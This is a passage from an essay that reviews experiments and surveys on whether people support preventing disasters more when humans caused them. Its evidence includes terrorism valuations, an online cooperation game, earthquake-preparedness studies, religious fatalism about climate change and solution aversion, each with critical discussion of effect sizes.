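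This is much bigger than the "not large" effect in the 1993 study, and it concerns human lives. However, terrorism and natural disasters differ in more than their causes. Viscusi mentions that terrorism creates dread and that people cannot choose to avoid it. He also found that "moral hazard" weakened support for victims of natural disasters. He means that some people take more risks because they expect insurance or public aid to cover their losses. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2006) give the example of people who build beachfront homes in a hurricane zone. A taxpayer who thinks these homeowners accepted the danger may be less willing to pay for their safety, whatever the taxpayer believes about the causes of hurricanes.

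US agencies valued small reductions in the risk of death at about $6.5 million per life saved, and many of the estimates behind this figure came from risks at work. In *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks*, Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues (2010) similarly suggest that the figure could double to about $13 million for terrorism, because people may dread terrorism more and see it as more ambiguous, less voluntary and less controllable. "Controllable" here means that people can control their own exposure, not that someone could prevent an attack.

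Anger at terrorists does not fully explain Viscusi's result, because his respondents valued preventing a traffic death about as highly as preventing a death from terrorism. Most drivers who kill someone do so by accident and provoke far less outrage than a bomber. The higher value placed on preventing traffic deaths could reflect a general preference for preventing deaths caused by humans, but it could also reflect self-interest, because traffic poses a greater personal risk.

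### Responsibility for one's own part

People who cause harm have a reason to repair it that bystanders lack. Dawson's *Taking Responsibility* tested how much this matters with 148 British adults, who imagined that a friend, a stream or a neighbour's dog had come to harm and that recovery would cost £3,000. In the higher-responsibility versions, participants had knowingly let the friend wear a defective seatbelt, poured toxic liquid into the stream, or failed to give the dog its medicine. In the lower-responsibility versions, they hadn't known about the seatbelt, a neighbour had accidentally knocked the liquid into the stream, or the dog had refused the medicine. Each participant read one scenario of each kind, from different settings, and said how much of the £3,000 they would pay.

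| Scenario | Average offer, lower responsibility | Average offer, higher responsibility | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's neck injury | £1,663 | £2,007 | £344 |
| Polluted stream | £1,091 | £1,894 | £803 |
| Neighbour's dog | £412 | £1,972 | £1,560 |

The difference in offers between the two versions was largest where the difference in how responsible people felt was also largest. On the 11-point responsibility scale, the versions differed by 2.5 points for the friend, 3.9 for the stream and 6.3 for the dog. In a regression on the combined answers, only a participant's sense of having created the risk significantly predicted the offer (standardised coefficient 0.38).

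Dawson concludes that responsibility matters but guilt does not, and advises people who communicate about risks to avoid provoking guilt. The data don't support such a sharp distinction. The guilt measure that didn't predict payment recorded whether people felt guilty in general around the time of the survey. The measure that did predict payment combined answers to two questions, including how guilty the participant felt about the harm in the scenario. Guilt about that harm may therefore account for much of the result.

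The findings seem to conflict with the Dutch experiment, in which moral responsibility had no apparent effect. One explanation is that in Dawson's scenarios the participant was close to the harm and the victim was often someone they knew. Few people are so directly involved in a national or global environmental problem. *Taking Responsibility* discusses research on the "diffusion of responsibility", in which people feel less obliged to act when many others could. A motorist may not worry much about the carbon dioxide from her commute because millions of other people drive to work too.

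The scenarios also concern repair rather than prevention, since the accident has already happened and the money pays for treatment or a clean-up. Participants read that paying the full £3,000 would use up all their savings, but their offers were hypothetical and they paid nothing.

### A game with real money

In *Attribution to anthropogenic causes helps prevent adverse events*, Diekert, Goeschl and König-Kersting (2025) tested, with real money at stake, whether people behave differently after learning that humans caused a particular disaster. Climate scientists now try to establish whether humans caused particular heatwaves and floods. The study recruited 3,031 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short online jobs, to play an abstract game that did not mention the climate.

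Each participant played two rounds, each time with a different stranger, and chose between a cautious and a risky action (labelled only A and B). A cautious player earned $1. A risky player earned $3 if the other player was cautious, but if both took the risk, both got nothing. The computer then drew a ball from an urn with 60 green and 40 red balls. If it was red, both players got nothing, whatever they had chosen. The game therefore had a human and a natural cause of loss, like a fishery that can collapse through overfishing or a change in ocean currents. At the end, the researchers paid each participant for one randomly chosen round.

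Participants knew the odds, including that about 40 in 100 players took the risky action. Given these odds, the cautious action paid an average of $0.60 (a 60% chance of $1) and the risky action paid $1.08 (a 36% chance of $3). A risky player who became cautious in the second round therefore gave up $0.48 on average for a better chance of earning something.

The researchers focused on 614 people who took the risky action in the first round and got nothing. Only some of them learned the cause before the second round. This information could not help them predict the second round's outcome, because the new partner was a random stranger and the new draw was independent of the last. Someone who cared only about future payoffs would have ignored it.

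| What players learned about the first round | Would caution have earned them $1? | Share who became cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Both players took the risk; the ball was green | Yes | 45% |
| The other player was cautious; the ball was red | No | 24% |
| Both players took the risk; the ball was red | No | 34% |
| Nothing about the cause | They couldn't tell | 32% |

People who learned that the cause was human were nearly twice as likely to become cautious as those who learned that it was natural. A gap this large would be very unlikely if the cause made no difference (p = 0.004). The p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points either way, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 7 to 35 points. The effect remained when the researchers accounted for age, sex, education and willingness to take risks.

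The comparison between human and natural causes is fairly reliable, because players controlled neither the colour of the ball nor their partner's choice. The comparison with people who learned nothing is less reliable, because in one version of the game participants had to bid for the information, and those who obtained it may have differed from the rest.

Diekert and colleagues estimate that knowing about a human cause prevents about a third of future man-made losses, since the chance of one fell from 29.4% to 17.9%. These figures appear to describe two players who both took the risk before and both received the same information. The chance that both take the risk again and the ball is green is 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.60, or 29.4%. If only one player knows about the human cause, the chance of a man-made loss falls by about a fifth, because that player's chance of taking the risk again drops from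 70% to 55%.

Guilt and regret are more plausible explanations for the result than anger. An angry player has no obvious reason to be gentler with the next stranger, and the players who lost money had taken the same action as the partner they might have blamed. Diekert and colleagues suggest guilt and regret as explanations but don't test them.

There is some evidence in the third row of the table on whether guilt or regret made players more cautious. These players had also clashed with a partner by taking the risk, so they had as much reason for guilt as those in the first row. But they had less to regret, because the ball was red and caution would have earned them nothing. If only guilt mattered, they should have become cautious about as often as the first group (45%), and if only regret mattered, about as often as the second (24%). The actual figure, 34%, is about halfway between and too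 imprecise to settle the question. If regret was the main reason, players were responding less to having done wrong than to seeing that a different choice would have worked, which is closer to the view that control matters more than cause. To test the role of responsibility, the researchers propose an experiment that assigns people their first action instead of letting them choose it.

Participants would also pay to learn the cause. Risky players who got nothing bid an average of 7 cents for the information between rounds and 9 cents after the last round, out of a maximum of 50 cents. They bid about as much when they had no decisions left to make, so curiosity may explain the bids. Between rounds, though, they bid less than other players did, perhaps because people who might be at fault are less keen to find out.

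### Is it a bias to pay more for equal losses?

Several of these researchers regard the preference as a mistake. In *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, Baron (1997) counts it as a bias when survey answers about what people value depend on whether humans or nature caused a change. He calls an answer biased if it depends on something that should not affect it, given the purpose of the measurement. If a government wants to know how much people value seabirds, the cause of the birds' deaths should not change the answer. Siegrist and Sütterlin warn that such feelings may lead to "biased and riskier decisions".

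Suppose a county can afford only one of two programmes. One would prevent four deaths from natural rockfalls, and the other would prevent three deaths from rockfalls caused by quarry blasting. If residents value preventing a human-caused death one and a half times as much as preventing a natural one, they will prefer the quarry programme, because preventing three human-caused deaths is worth as much to them as preventing 4.5 natural ones. If the county funds the programme they prefer, one more person will die than if it had funded the other.

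Defenders of the preference can reply that a human cause may recur. The quarry will go on blasting, and if the county tolerates it, other companies may become careless too. The county can deter companies, but deterrence has no effect on natural hazards. People also tend to think they can do more about man-made dangers. In *Perceptions of ecological risk from natural hazards*, 68 respondents rated natural hazards as "far less avoidable" than technological ones.

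This reply is partly right, but it shows that the losses in such examples may not be equal. If stopping the blasting would also prevent two deaths elsewhere, the quarry programme saves five lives, and the county should choose it without giving human causes any extra weight. Natural causes can also recur. In Siegrist's scenarios, the oil seep may continue for centuries, whereas engineers can repair a platform. Deterrence also depends on who pays. If taxpayers fund the repairs, the company has less reason to be careful next time.

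The reply that a human cause wrongs someone does apply when the losses are equal. A resident might believe that the county has a stronger duty to stop a company from endangering people than to protect them from bad luck, and might accept an additional death to fulfill that duty. Many people would not, but that disagreement is moral, and more information about rockfalls will not resolve it. If the purpose of the survey is to predict how residents will vote on a tax, the county should count their moral objections along with everything else.

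This defence works for anger and guilt, but not for a dislike of artificial hazards where nobody has done wrong. It is hard to see why a burn from a power line should count for more than an equally severe burn from lightning. Researchers could separate these motives by telling people that nobody was at fault and that both dangers are equally likely to recur. Any remaining preference for preventing the artificial harm would be much harder to defend.

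In the online game, earlier rounds did not affect the odds for the next one, so the recurrence argument does not apply. Diekert and colleagues note that a well-informed player who reacts to the cause could be said to make a costly error. But on the odds that participants received, a player who becomes cautious loses 48 cents on average, while the stranger they play with gains 72 cents, because the two no longer clash. When danger comes from everyone pursuing their own advantage, a response that looks irrational for one person may leave the group better off.

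### From birds to catastrophes

Nobody in these experiments faced a catastrophe, and whether the outrage effect would matter for one depends largely on how the effect grows with the size of the harm. If outrage adds a fixed amount, like Anna's $150 in the river town, it is small compared with 10% of US GDP, which is roughly $9,000 per resident. If it multiplies what people would pay for protection by, say, 1.5, someone who would pay $6,000 to prevent a natural catastrophe would pay $9,000 to prevent a man-made one.

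The evidence is divided on whether human causation multiplies the amount people will pay or adds a fixed sum. Viscusi's respondents placed a higher value on each death from terrorism, which suggests multiplication, at least over the range of deaths he asked about. Research on punishment points towards a fixed sum. In an experiment on lawsuits against companies, described by Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, people were equally outraged by a company's behaviour whether the harm was mild or severe. They did want the company to pay more in damages when the harm was severe, but punishing a company is different from paying to prevent the harm oneself.

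People also generally respond weakly to the size of a benefit. Baron cites a study of car safety devices in which people would pay only about 20% more for three times the reduction in risk. If willingness to pay barely rises with the number of lives at stake, an experiment involving 1,200 birds may predict fairly well how people answer a survey about a catastrophe, but it would be weak evidence of whether they would accept a tax large enough to prevent one.

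Catastrophes also tend to have mixed causes. Diekert and colleagues cite an analysis of China's July 2023 heatwave, which found that such heat would occur about once in 250 years without human influence on the climate but now occurs about once in five. In the game, players who learned that both causes had operated behaved much like players who learned nothing. The cause of a disaster may therefore affect what people do only if they believe the disaster would not have happened without human action.

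The game also had only two players, who learned the cause after losing money. Either player could have prevented a man-made loss by being cautious, but one person can do almost nothing about a global danger. With an unprecedented catastrophe, such as a nuclear war that ends civilisation, people have no earlier loss to regret, so any anger or guilt would have to come from imagining the catastrophe.

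## The view that control matters more than cause

In the online game, as in most oil spills and accidents, a loss with a human cause was also one that somebody could have prevented, so it is hard to tell whether people respond to the human cause or to whether the loss can be prevented. The view that control matters more than cause holds that they respond only to whether it can be prevented. If so, people who attribute a danger to nature, God or fate will be less willing than others to pay for prevention only if they think it is less likely to work.

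If this view is right, governments do not need to change people's beliefs about causes in order to win support for prevention. Officials are unlikely to persuade a devout citizen that God has no part in floods, but they may well persuade her that an embankment keeps water out.

### Changing only response efficacy

In the river town, Ben's expected loss is $1,000 and the tax is $400. He sees no wrongdoing to stop, so he will vote for the tax if he thinks replanting would remove more than 40% of the danger, whatever he believes about the rain. Anna would pay an extra $150 to see the logging end, so she will vote for the tax if she thinks replanting would remove more than 25% of the danger.

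| Share of the danger that replanting removes (e) | Ben's total | Anna's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −$400 | −$250 |
| 20% | −$200 | −$50 |
| 30% | −$100 | +$50 |
| 50% | +$100 | +$250 |

If Anna and Ben agree about e, they vote differently only when e is between 25% and 40%. Outside that range, Anna's anger at the loggers has no effect on how she votes. The control view is strongest when most people think a measure either works well or hardly works.

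Greater fear does not increase a complete fatalist's support for prevention. If Ben came to think the flood was ten times as likely, his expected loss would rise to $10,000, but his total would still be −$400 because his e is zero. A campaign that only stresses how terrible a danger is could even reduce support if it makes people think that nothing can stop the danger.

### Why some buildings fall

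NZSM Online's *Earthquake Perceptions* summarises work by the psychologist John McClure, who argues that people often fail to distinguish an earthquake's damage from its uncontrollable force. He and his colleagues tested whether describing the damage differently could correct this.

They relied on the principle from attribution theory that people explain an outcome by whatever varies with it. If every building in a street collapses, the obvious explanation is the strength of the earthquake, but if only one collapses, there was probably something wrong with that building.

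McClure, Walkey and Allen (1999), in *When earthquake damage is seen as preventable*, compared selective damage with general destruction in one study of students and another of the general public. Both groups judged selective damage more preventable. In four further studies, McClure, Allen and Walkey (2001), in *Countering fatalism*, also varied whether other earthquakes had damaged similar buildings. Readers attributed the damage more to building design, and thought it more preventable, when it was selective and when similar buildings had been damaged elsewhere. McClure, Sutton and Wilson (2007) obtained the same result by including engineers' statements that the damaged buildings were poorly designed.

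These scenarios concerned distant or unnamed earthquakes. McClure and Velluppillai (2013), in *The effects of news media reports on earthquake attributions and preventability judgments*, used an earthquake their participants knew well, the one in Christchurch, New Zealand, in February 2011. They approached people in central Wellington and gave each person one of two articles assembled from real newspaper reports. The fatalistic article described flattened buildings and quoted a man who said that if nature drags things away from the foundations, "there's nothing you can do". The informed article explained that old buildings had mostly performed poorly and new ones had performed well.

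| Average answer (75 people) | Fatalistic article | Informed article |
|---|---|---|
| The damage was preventable (1 to 7) | 3.93 | 5.07 |
| Poor design explains the damage (1 to 7) | 3.92 | 4.78 |
| A powerful earthquake explains the damage (1 to 7) | 5.21 | 5.00 |
| Share of the city's buildings badly damaged | 52.4% | 52.6% |

The last row shows that both groups thought the earthquake had damaged about the same share of buildings. The informed article therefore seems to have convinced readers that more of the disaster was avoidable (a higher e) without making them think it was less extensive (a lower L).

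Readers could take their answers almost directly from the articles, though, so a difference of about one point is not surprising. The effect was also limited to judgments about Christchurch. The informed article made no difference to how far participants agreed with four general statements, such as that nothing would help in an earthquake.

A bigger problem for the control view is that poor design is a human cause, so readers who learned that poorly designed buildings had collapsed learned about human error and a remedy at the same time. Both groups gave the earthquake's power about the same weight, which suggests that these readers still saw a natural cause but added a human one. A cleaner test would describe a natural weakness that engineers can correct, such as soft ground under a building. If readers then judged the damage more preventable and were more willing to pay for stronger foundations,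 human error could not be the reason.

### Do people act on what they think is preventable?

None of these experiments asked anyone to pay for anything, and the evidence on whether people act on such judgments is mixed. McClure and Velluppillai cite a study by Turner and colleagues in which residents of an earthquake-prone area who agreed with fatalistic statements had prepared less. *Are two earthquakes better than one?*, a comparison of three New Zealand cities, also reports more preparation in Christchurch, where people were least fatalistic, than in Palmerston North. But Christchurch had recently suffered a disastrous earthquake, which could by itself explain why people there had prepared more.

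Hurnen and McClure (1997), in *The Effect of Increased Earthquake Knowledge on Perceived Preventability of Earthquake Damage*, found a less encouraging result. They quizzed 96 residents of a Wellington suburb about earthquake safety and went through the answers with each person. Afterward, residents rated damage as more preventable. Average ratings on a five-point scale rose from 3.4 to 4.0 for damage in general and from 2.7 to 3.5 for buildings. There was no comparison group, and some residents may have given the answer they thought the interviewer wanted. More importantly, people who had rated damage as more preventable before the lesson had not prepared more (the correlations were −0.05 and −0.11). With about 100 people, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.2 to stand out from chance, so there may still be a weak link.

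The 1999 studies also compared willingness to take risks with a general sense of control over one's life, as traits that might explain why some people prepare. In both studies, people who avoided risks had prepared more. The sense of control was associated with how participants judged or explained the damage, but McClure, Walkey and Allen do not report that it was associated with preparation.

Hurnen and McClure suggest that residents may have regarded preparation as the government's job. If so, their inaction is weak evidence of whether they would support a public programme. A woman might keep no emergency water at home but still vote for a tax to strengthen the local school, because she thinks engineers can make schools safe and the state should pay them to do it.

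### Paying to prevent floods and watching for asteroids

Guiso and Jappelli (2024) tested support for a public programme more directly. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Prevent Natural Disasters?*, they surveyed about 5,000 Italians on whether they would support a public fund to protect areas at risk of floods and landslides, and how much they would contribute each year. The researchers randomly assigned what each person read before answering.

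Of those who read no extra information, 52.1% supported the fund, 18.4% did not and 29.5% were undecided. Half of the supporters offered €25 a year or less, and the average was about €63. Other respondents first read about a flood in the Romagna region in May 2023, which killed 15 people and displaced some 40,000. Reading about it raised support by 9.3 percentage points. Adding that the damage came to nearly €9 billion made no clear further difference.

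The description of the flood mentioned record rain and rivers that burst their banks but named no culprit, so people evidently don't need one to offer money. However, Guiso and Jappelli did not vary the cause. Many Italians probably associate such floods with climate change, and an earlier round of the survey asked about "natural disasters linked to climate change".

Half of the respondents also read a warning that the fund would fail if only a few people contributed. The warning reduced support by about 6 points, apparently because people doubted that others would pay, though it could have increased support by making each contribution seem more important. Among those who had read nothing about the Romagna flood, support fell from 52.1% to about 46%. The most natural explanation is that the warning lowered e, since it did not make floods seem less likely or less harmful.

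Guiso and Jappelli found no interaction between the two messages, which means that the warning lowered support by roughly the same amount whether or not people had read about the flood. They write at one point that it affected only people who had not read about the flood, but their estimates don't support this. Someone who read both messages was only about 2 or 3 points more likely to support the fund than someone who read neither.

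The warning was about a voluntary fund. Citizens who refuse to give because their neighbours won't might still accept a tax that everyone has to pay.

People can take a danger seriously and want experts to deal with it even when it has no human cause, as with asteroids. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of US adults said that monitoring asteroids and other objects that could hit the Earth should be a top priority for NASA, compared with 12% for sending astronauts to the Moon. But respondents gave up nothing by ranking NASA's tasks, so the result is weak evidence of what they would pay.

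### If God is in control

If the control view is right, Billet's believers in a divine end support extreme action less because they think human effort is futile. But belief in God's control could lower support in other ways. A believer may trust that God will not let a disaster happen, which lowers p. She may expect the world to end soon anyway, which lowers L because there is less of a future to protect. Her belief lowers e only if she thinks no human measure could change the outcome.

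*End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance* (Barker and Bearce, 2013) found that Americans who believe in the Second Coming of Jesus were less likely to support policies against global warming. According to Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?*, the belief lowered by more than 12 percent the probability that a person strongly agreed the government should act.

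Barker and Bearce argue that believers see efforts to preserve the planet as "ultimately futile". Their argument is mainly about how long the benefits would last, rather than about response efficacy. Suppose a sea wall would prevent equal damage every year for 200 years. A believer who expects the world to end in 50 years will count only a quarter of the benefit, so her L is lower, but her e is the same if she agrees with the engineers about how well the wall works.

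Their questions also make the result hard to interpret. They asked whether Jesus will return to Earth "someday", and 56% of respondents said yes. Someone who expects Jesus in 10,000 years would also have said yes. In Religion & Liberty Online's *Is Belief in the Second Coming of Christ Bad for Creation?*, Joe Carter objects that all orthodox Christians hold this belief, which has been in the Nicene Creed since at least 381. On climate, they asked whether respondents agreed that global warming requires "immediate government action" to prevent "catastrophic loss of life". Religion Dispatches points out that a Christian might disagree because she distrusts government, or because she thinks the Bible, not science, foretells how the world will end.

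The Religion Dispatches essay draws on 14 months of interviews and focus groups with conservative Christians. At a small Pentecostal church where the pastor preached that the last days had come, some members sounded fatalistic. One woman said of polar bears that "there's nothing really that they can do", and another agreed that "we can't stop it". But people who believed in the Second Coming without thinking it was near almost always described a duty to look after the environment. Most participants rejected the idea that their beliefs justified doing nothing, and mentioned that they had bank accounts and sent their children to college. This suggests that fatalism comes from a belief that the end is close and settled, which only some of those who answered yes in Barker and Bearce's study would share.

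*Telling Americans God is In Control of Earth's Future Saps Their Concern* describes a later experiment that tried to change beliefs about divine control among more than 3,300 US adults. Some read a fictitious article claiming that religious scholars agree that God, not humanity, controls the Earth's future. Others read a nearly identical article claiming that humanity is in control, and a third group read nothing. People who read that God is in control were less likely than those who read that humans are in control to see climate change as a major problem, to want policy to address it, or to request information about it from the US weather and ocean agency.

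This is good evidence that beliefs about who is in control can affect attitudes to a danger. It is weaker evidence about response efficacy, because the article also made climate change seem less serious. The politicians and activists quoted in the study also offer reassurance more than despair. Congressman Tim Walberg told a town hall in 2017 that if there is a real problem, God "can take care of it". A voter who agrees with him has a low p and may have no opinion about whether carbon taxes work. The message that humans are in control also had the stronger effect, so much of the difference between the groups came from people who became more concerned.

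The same researchers analysed a survey of over 5,300 Americans. Those who agreed that God would not allow humans to destroy the Earth were less likely to support climate policies and also less likely to believe that humans cause climate change. Beliefs about control may therefore shape beliefs about cause, although researchers usually assume the reverse.

### Stewardship

Belief in God can also encourage people to act. Many Christians believe in stewardship, the idea that God gave humans the responsibility to care for the Earth. *Religion, environmental guilt, and pro-environmental support* (Eom, Tok and colleagues, 2021) compared this belief with belief in a controlling god in three studies of 1,970 American Christians. Belief in stewardship was associated with more guilt about the environment, and belief in a controlling god was associated with less. People who felt more guilt gave more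 support to environmental groups and policies.

Most of the associations were small. In the second study, the standardised coefficient linking belief in a controlling god to policy support was −0.035 through guilt and −0.043 directly, or about −0.08 in total. Only the path through guilt was statistically significant. In the third study, the total was about −0.15. The total for stewardship was about 0.17 in both studies. Identifying as a Republican had a direct coefficient of −0.33 in the second study, about four times the total for belief in a controlling god.

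These results partly fit the control view. All the participants were Christians, yet their support varied with whether they thought humans had a part to play. But Eom and colleagues measured guilt, not whether people thought the policies would work. Guilt belongs with moral value, m, so the results fit the outrage view at least as well. Guilt and control may also be connected, since people rarely feel guilty about things they think they could not have changed. A believer who thinks God decides everything may feel less guilt because she feels less control.

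The third study was an experiment, but it doesn't resolve this because its two texts did not create a clean contrast. The text about stewardship slightly strengthened participants' belief in stewardship, as intended, but the text about a controlling god unexpectedly strengthened it by about the same amount.

Djupe and Burge (2022) argue in *Divine attribution?* that religion affects support for government action on climate change only among people who reject the idea that humans are causing it. They base this on a 2012 telephone survey of 1,018 American adults. They reason that if humans are causing the warming, "there are a number of solutions available", but if the process is natural or divine, government action is superfluous.

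This inference can be wrong, but many citizens probably make it, which would explain why people who believe in a human cause so often support action.

### Fatalism about dangers that humans cause

Research on climate change suggests that many people who blame humans for a danger do not support action if they doubt that it will work, as we would expect if control matters more than cause. Mayer and Smith (2019), in *Unstoppable climate change?*, compared survey answers across countries and found that people who regard climate change as unstoppable are less willing to pay to address it and less likely to change their behaviour. People who fully accept that humans are responsible can still think climate change is unstoppable, because they may expect other countries to keep burning coal or think that the warming has already gone too far. Some people similarly believe that companies will build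 advanced AI whatever governments or the public do.

Akesson and colleagues found something similar in the COVID-19 pandemic, when people could slow the spread by changing their behaviour. In an experiment reported in *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, they showed people in the United States and Britain either a high or a low expert estimate of how infectious the virus was. The more infectious people believed the virus to be, the less willing they were to take precautions such as social distancing. If fear were the main motive, believing the virus was more infectious should have made them more willing.

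A calculation shows why this response may be reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man has 40 risky encounters and could cut them to 20 by staying at home more. If each carries a 2% chance of infection, his total risk falls from 55% to 33%, so the precaution removes about 40% of the danger. If each carries a 20% chance, his risk falls only from nearly 100% to 99%. The same precaution then removes about 1% of the danger, and he has little selfish reason to take it. A more infectious virus raises p but can lower e by a much larger factor.

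The calculation covers only his own risk of infection. If he stays at home, he may also avoid infecting others, or delay his own infection until hospitals have room. Health officials who want people to take precautions against a very infectious disease may need to stress these benefits, because the usual warning about how easily it spreads could make people less careful.

### When nobody can see prevention working

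Even people who at first believe in a measure may lose confidence in it, because successful prevention is usually invisible. An embankment that holds doesn't make the news, but a flood makes people doubt the embankment even if no engineer could have stopped that much water. *Natural Disasters and the Intangibility of Risk Reduction*, a work in progress by Cherry, Loewenstein and a third economist, studies this in a laboratory game.

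Participants can contribute money to reduce one source of danger but can do nothing about another. In some versions of the game they learn which source caused a loss, and in others they learn only that a loss occurred. The economists also vary whether each contribution reduces the danger a little or contributions help only once the group's total reaches a threshold.

Participants contributed less after a loss when they did not know its source. When they knew the source, they responded more strongly to losses from the one they could influence than to losses from the one they could not. They also contributed more after seeing that earlier prevention had succeeded.

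Their reaction to unexplained losses makes sense if they were unsure whether their contributions did any good. Suppose a player thinks there is a 50% chance that prevention works. The uncontrollable source causes losses in 10% of rounds, and the other source causes them in 5% of rounds if prevention works and 20% if it doesn't. Ignoring rounds in which both sources cause losses, the chance of an unexplained loss is 15% if prevention works and 30% if it doesn't. After such a loss, the player should lower her confidence in prevention from 50% to 33%. If she learns that the loss came from the uncontrollable source, her confidence should stay at 50%, because that source is equally likely to cause a loss whether or not prevention works.

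Information about causes can thus increase support for prevention even when the cause is natural. Residents who learn that an exceptional storm overwhelmed a sound embankment may keep paying for it, while those who hear only that the town flooded may conclude that they have wasted their money. Cherry and Loewenstein recommend policies that help people see what caused a loss, though this would be difficult for a catastrophe that has never happened.

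### Fatalism as an excuse

The control view assumes that people first decide prevention is useless and then refuse to pay, but they may decide it is useless because they don't want to pay. A resident who doesn't want to pay $400 can say that replanting never works, which sounds better than admitting she would rather keep the money. One of the Pentecostal churchgoers called climate research a waste of money because it would not help. Her remark doesn't show whether she objected first to the cost or to the futility.

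The same doubt applies to surveys that link religious belief to opposition. Religion News Service's *Faith and politics mix to drive evangelical Christians' climate change denial* (2020) reports that end-times theology is still linked to opposition after researchers account for political ideology. But the article describes a "chicken and egg" problem, since people raised in conservative households may adopt a theology that suits their politics.

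The Italian experiment is better evidence. The people who read that the flood fund might fail were no stingier than the others to begin with, so the warning itself must have lowered their support. But it may have done this by giving them an excuse. A respondent who would have been embarrassed to refuse could now say that there was no point in paying when others wouldn't. The result would look the same whether the warning changed what people believed or only made it less embarrassing to refuse.

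People's neglect of very cheap precautions is some evidence against the excuse theory. Many residents in the study by Turner and colleagues had no working torch, radio or first-aid kit, although most said they expected an earthquake. People have little need for an excuse to avoid buying something as cheap as a torch. But they also neglect cheap precautions for reasons unrelated to fatalism, such as forgetfulness.

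Researchers could test the objection by varying the price before they ask about effectiveness. In the river town, they might tell half the households that replanting will cost them $400 each and the other half that the national government will pay. If fatalism is a sincere belief, both groups should give similar estimates of how much danger replanting would remove. If it is an excuse, the households that expect a bill should give lower estimates.

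## The view that causal beliefs mostly reflect politics

People may choose their explanation of a danger to suit what they already want or what their party tells them. For example, a resident who doesn't want to pay for replanting can claim that it never works, but she can also deny that logging contributed to the flood. If most people choose their explanations this way, a government that convinces them of the true cause will gain little support for prevention, because their view of the cause was never the reason for their vote.

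Climate change is a good test of this view because politicians in many countries disagree about its cause and its remedy, and researchers have asked tens of thousands of people about both. There is less research on the loss of species.

### Surveys on climate change and species loss

Cologna, Meiler and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*, combined a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries with estimates of how much of each country's population had experienced extreme weather over the past few decades. Respondents rated how much climate change had increased the impact of droughts, heatwaves, wildfires, heavy rain, floods and storms in their country, and how much they supported five climate policies. Higher taxes on carbon-intensive foods were "very much" supported by 22% and higher taxes on fossil fuels by 29%, compared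 with 75% for more sustainable energy and 82% for protecting forests and other land.

People who linked extreme weather more strongly to climate change gave more support to the five policies taken together. For five of the seven types of extreme weather studied, the share of a country's population exposed did not predict support. Support was higher in countries with more exposure to wildfires and lower in those with more exposure to heavy rain, but neither association remained after the researchers adjusted for each country's land area and general level of belief in climate change.

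The survey by Cologna and colleagues does not establish that how people explain a disaster matters more than whether they live through one. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not tell which respondents had been in a flood or a fire. They compared each person's own explanation with the average experience of a whole country, so a woman who lives on a dry hill in a flood-prone country counts as heavily exposed. This comparison could easily hide an effect of personal experience.

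The question about weather also did not ask whether humans cause climate change. Someone who thinks the climate is warming naturally could still give the highest rating by blaming heatwaves on that warming. Anyone who says that climate change has greatly increased the impact of floods is also saying that floods have become worse. In the formula p × L × e + m − c, such a person has a high p × L, which would be a reason to support prevention whatever the cause.

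Shreedhar (2026), in *Mental models of the sixth mass extinction reveal pathways*, asked about human causes more directly. In July 2022 she surveyed 739 UK adults about the "sixth mass extinction", the name some scientists give to the current rapid loss of species. Only 28% had heard of it. After reading an explanation, 93% agreed it was happening and 95% attributed it to human activities.

Respondents' ratings of causes fell into two clusters. One contained direct human causes, such as changes in land use, resource extraction and man-made climate change. People who gave these causes more weight were more supportive of far-reaching change, such as stronger environmental protection and carbon neutrality (standardised coefficient 0.44). Those who gave more weight to the other cluster, which Shreedhar calls external, were less supportive (−0.20).

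The external cluster includes animal diseases but also historical events such as colonialism, which is human action, so the negative coefficient doesn't show that people who blame nature or fate oppose action. These causes are probably alike in that nobody in Britain today can do much about them. If so, the result fits the view that whether people can control a cause matters more than what the cause is.

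The coefficient of 0.44 is also hard to interpret. Almost everyone accepted a human cause, so it mostly compares people who gave human causes a lot of weight with people who gave them somewhat less. The questions about causes and remedies also overlap, since naming habitat destruction as a major cause comes close to saying that people should stop it.

In Shreedhar's study, the main predictor of people's willingness to change their own lives was how effective they thought the change would be. People who believed in direct human causes were more willing to change what they bought and to reduce waste, but not to volunteer or take part in politics.

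### How politics could produce the same results

If Anna and Ben each take both opinions from their parties, neither opinion has to cause the other, and the same could be true of opinions about climate change. Cologna and colleagues found that people on the left were more likely both to link extreme weather to climate change and to support climate policies.

Religious people, too, were more likely to do both, although the American research on end-times belief would suggest the opposite. Whatever connects religion to opposition in the United States is evidently not shared by religious people everywhere. This fits the idea that the connection comes partly from American politics.

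Support for a policy could also shape beliefs about the problem. Campbell and Kay (2014) argue in *Solution Aversion* that people who dislike the usual remedy for a problem become sceptical about the problem itself. They suggest that Republicans doubt environmental science partly because they associate it with government regulation.

Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes an experiment in which Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, then evaluated a policy to deal with it. When the policy was a carbon tax or another form of regulation, 22% of Republicans said they believed temperatures would rise by at least that much. When it relied on the free market, for example through new green technology, 55% did. The policy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

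Campbell and Kay found that liberals, like conservatives, played down a problem more when they disliked the proposed remedy. In a study of violent break-ins, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen if the proposed solution was to loosen gun laws.

These experiments are good evidence that a remedy can influence beliefs about a danger, but their samples ranged from only 120 to 188 people, so the size of the influence is very uncertain. If about 40 Republicans read each version of the climate text, the margin of error on the 33-point gap would be roughly 20 points either way.

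It is also unclear whether the remedy changed anyone's view of the cause. Duke Today reports that participants answered a question about how much temperatures would rise, but Physics Today's *Journalists examine the solution aversion response to climate science* quotes an account in which they said whether humans were causing climate change. If Duke Today is right, the remedy affected how much warming participants expected, and Republicans could have doubted the forecast while still accepting a human cause.

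Republicans who see a forecast of warming next to a proposal for a carbon tax may trust the forecast less because they guess that a Democrat wrote it, even if they don't object to the tax. Researchers could separate this distrust from aversion to the tax by attributing the proposal to a well-known Republican. If Republicans still doubted the warming, they would be reacting to the tax and not to its supporters.

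### Politicians and their voters

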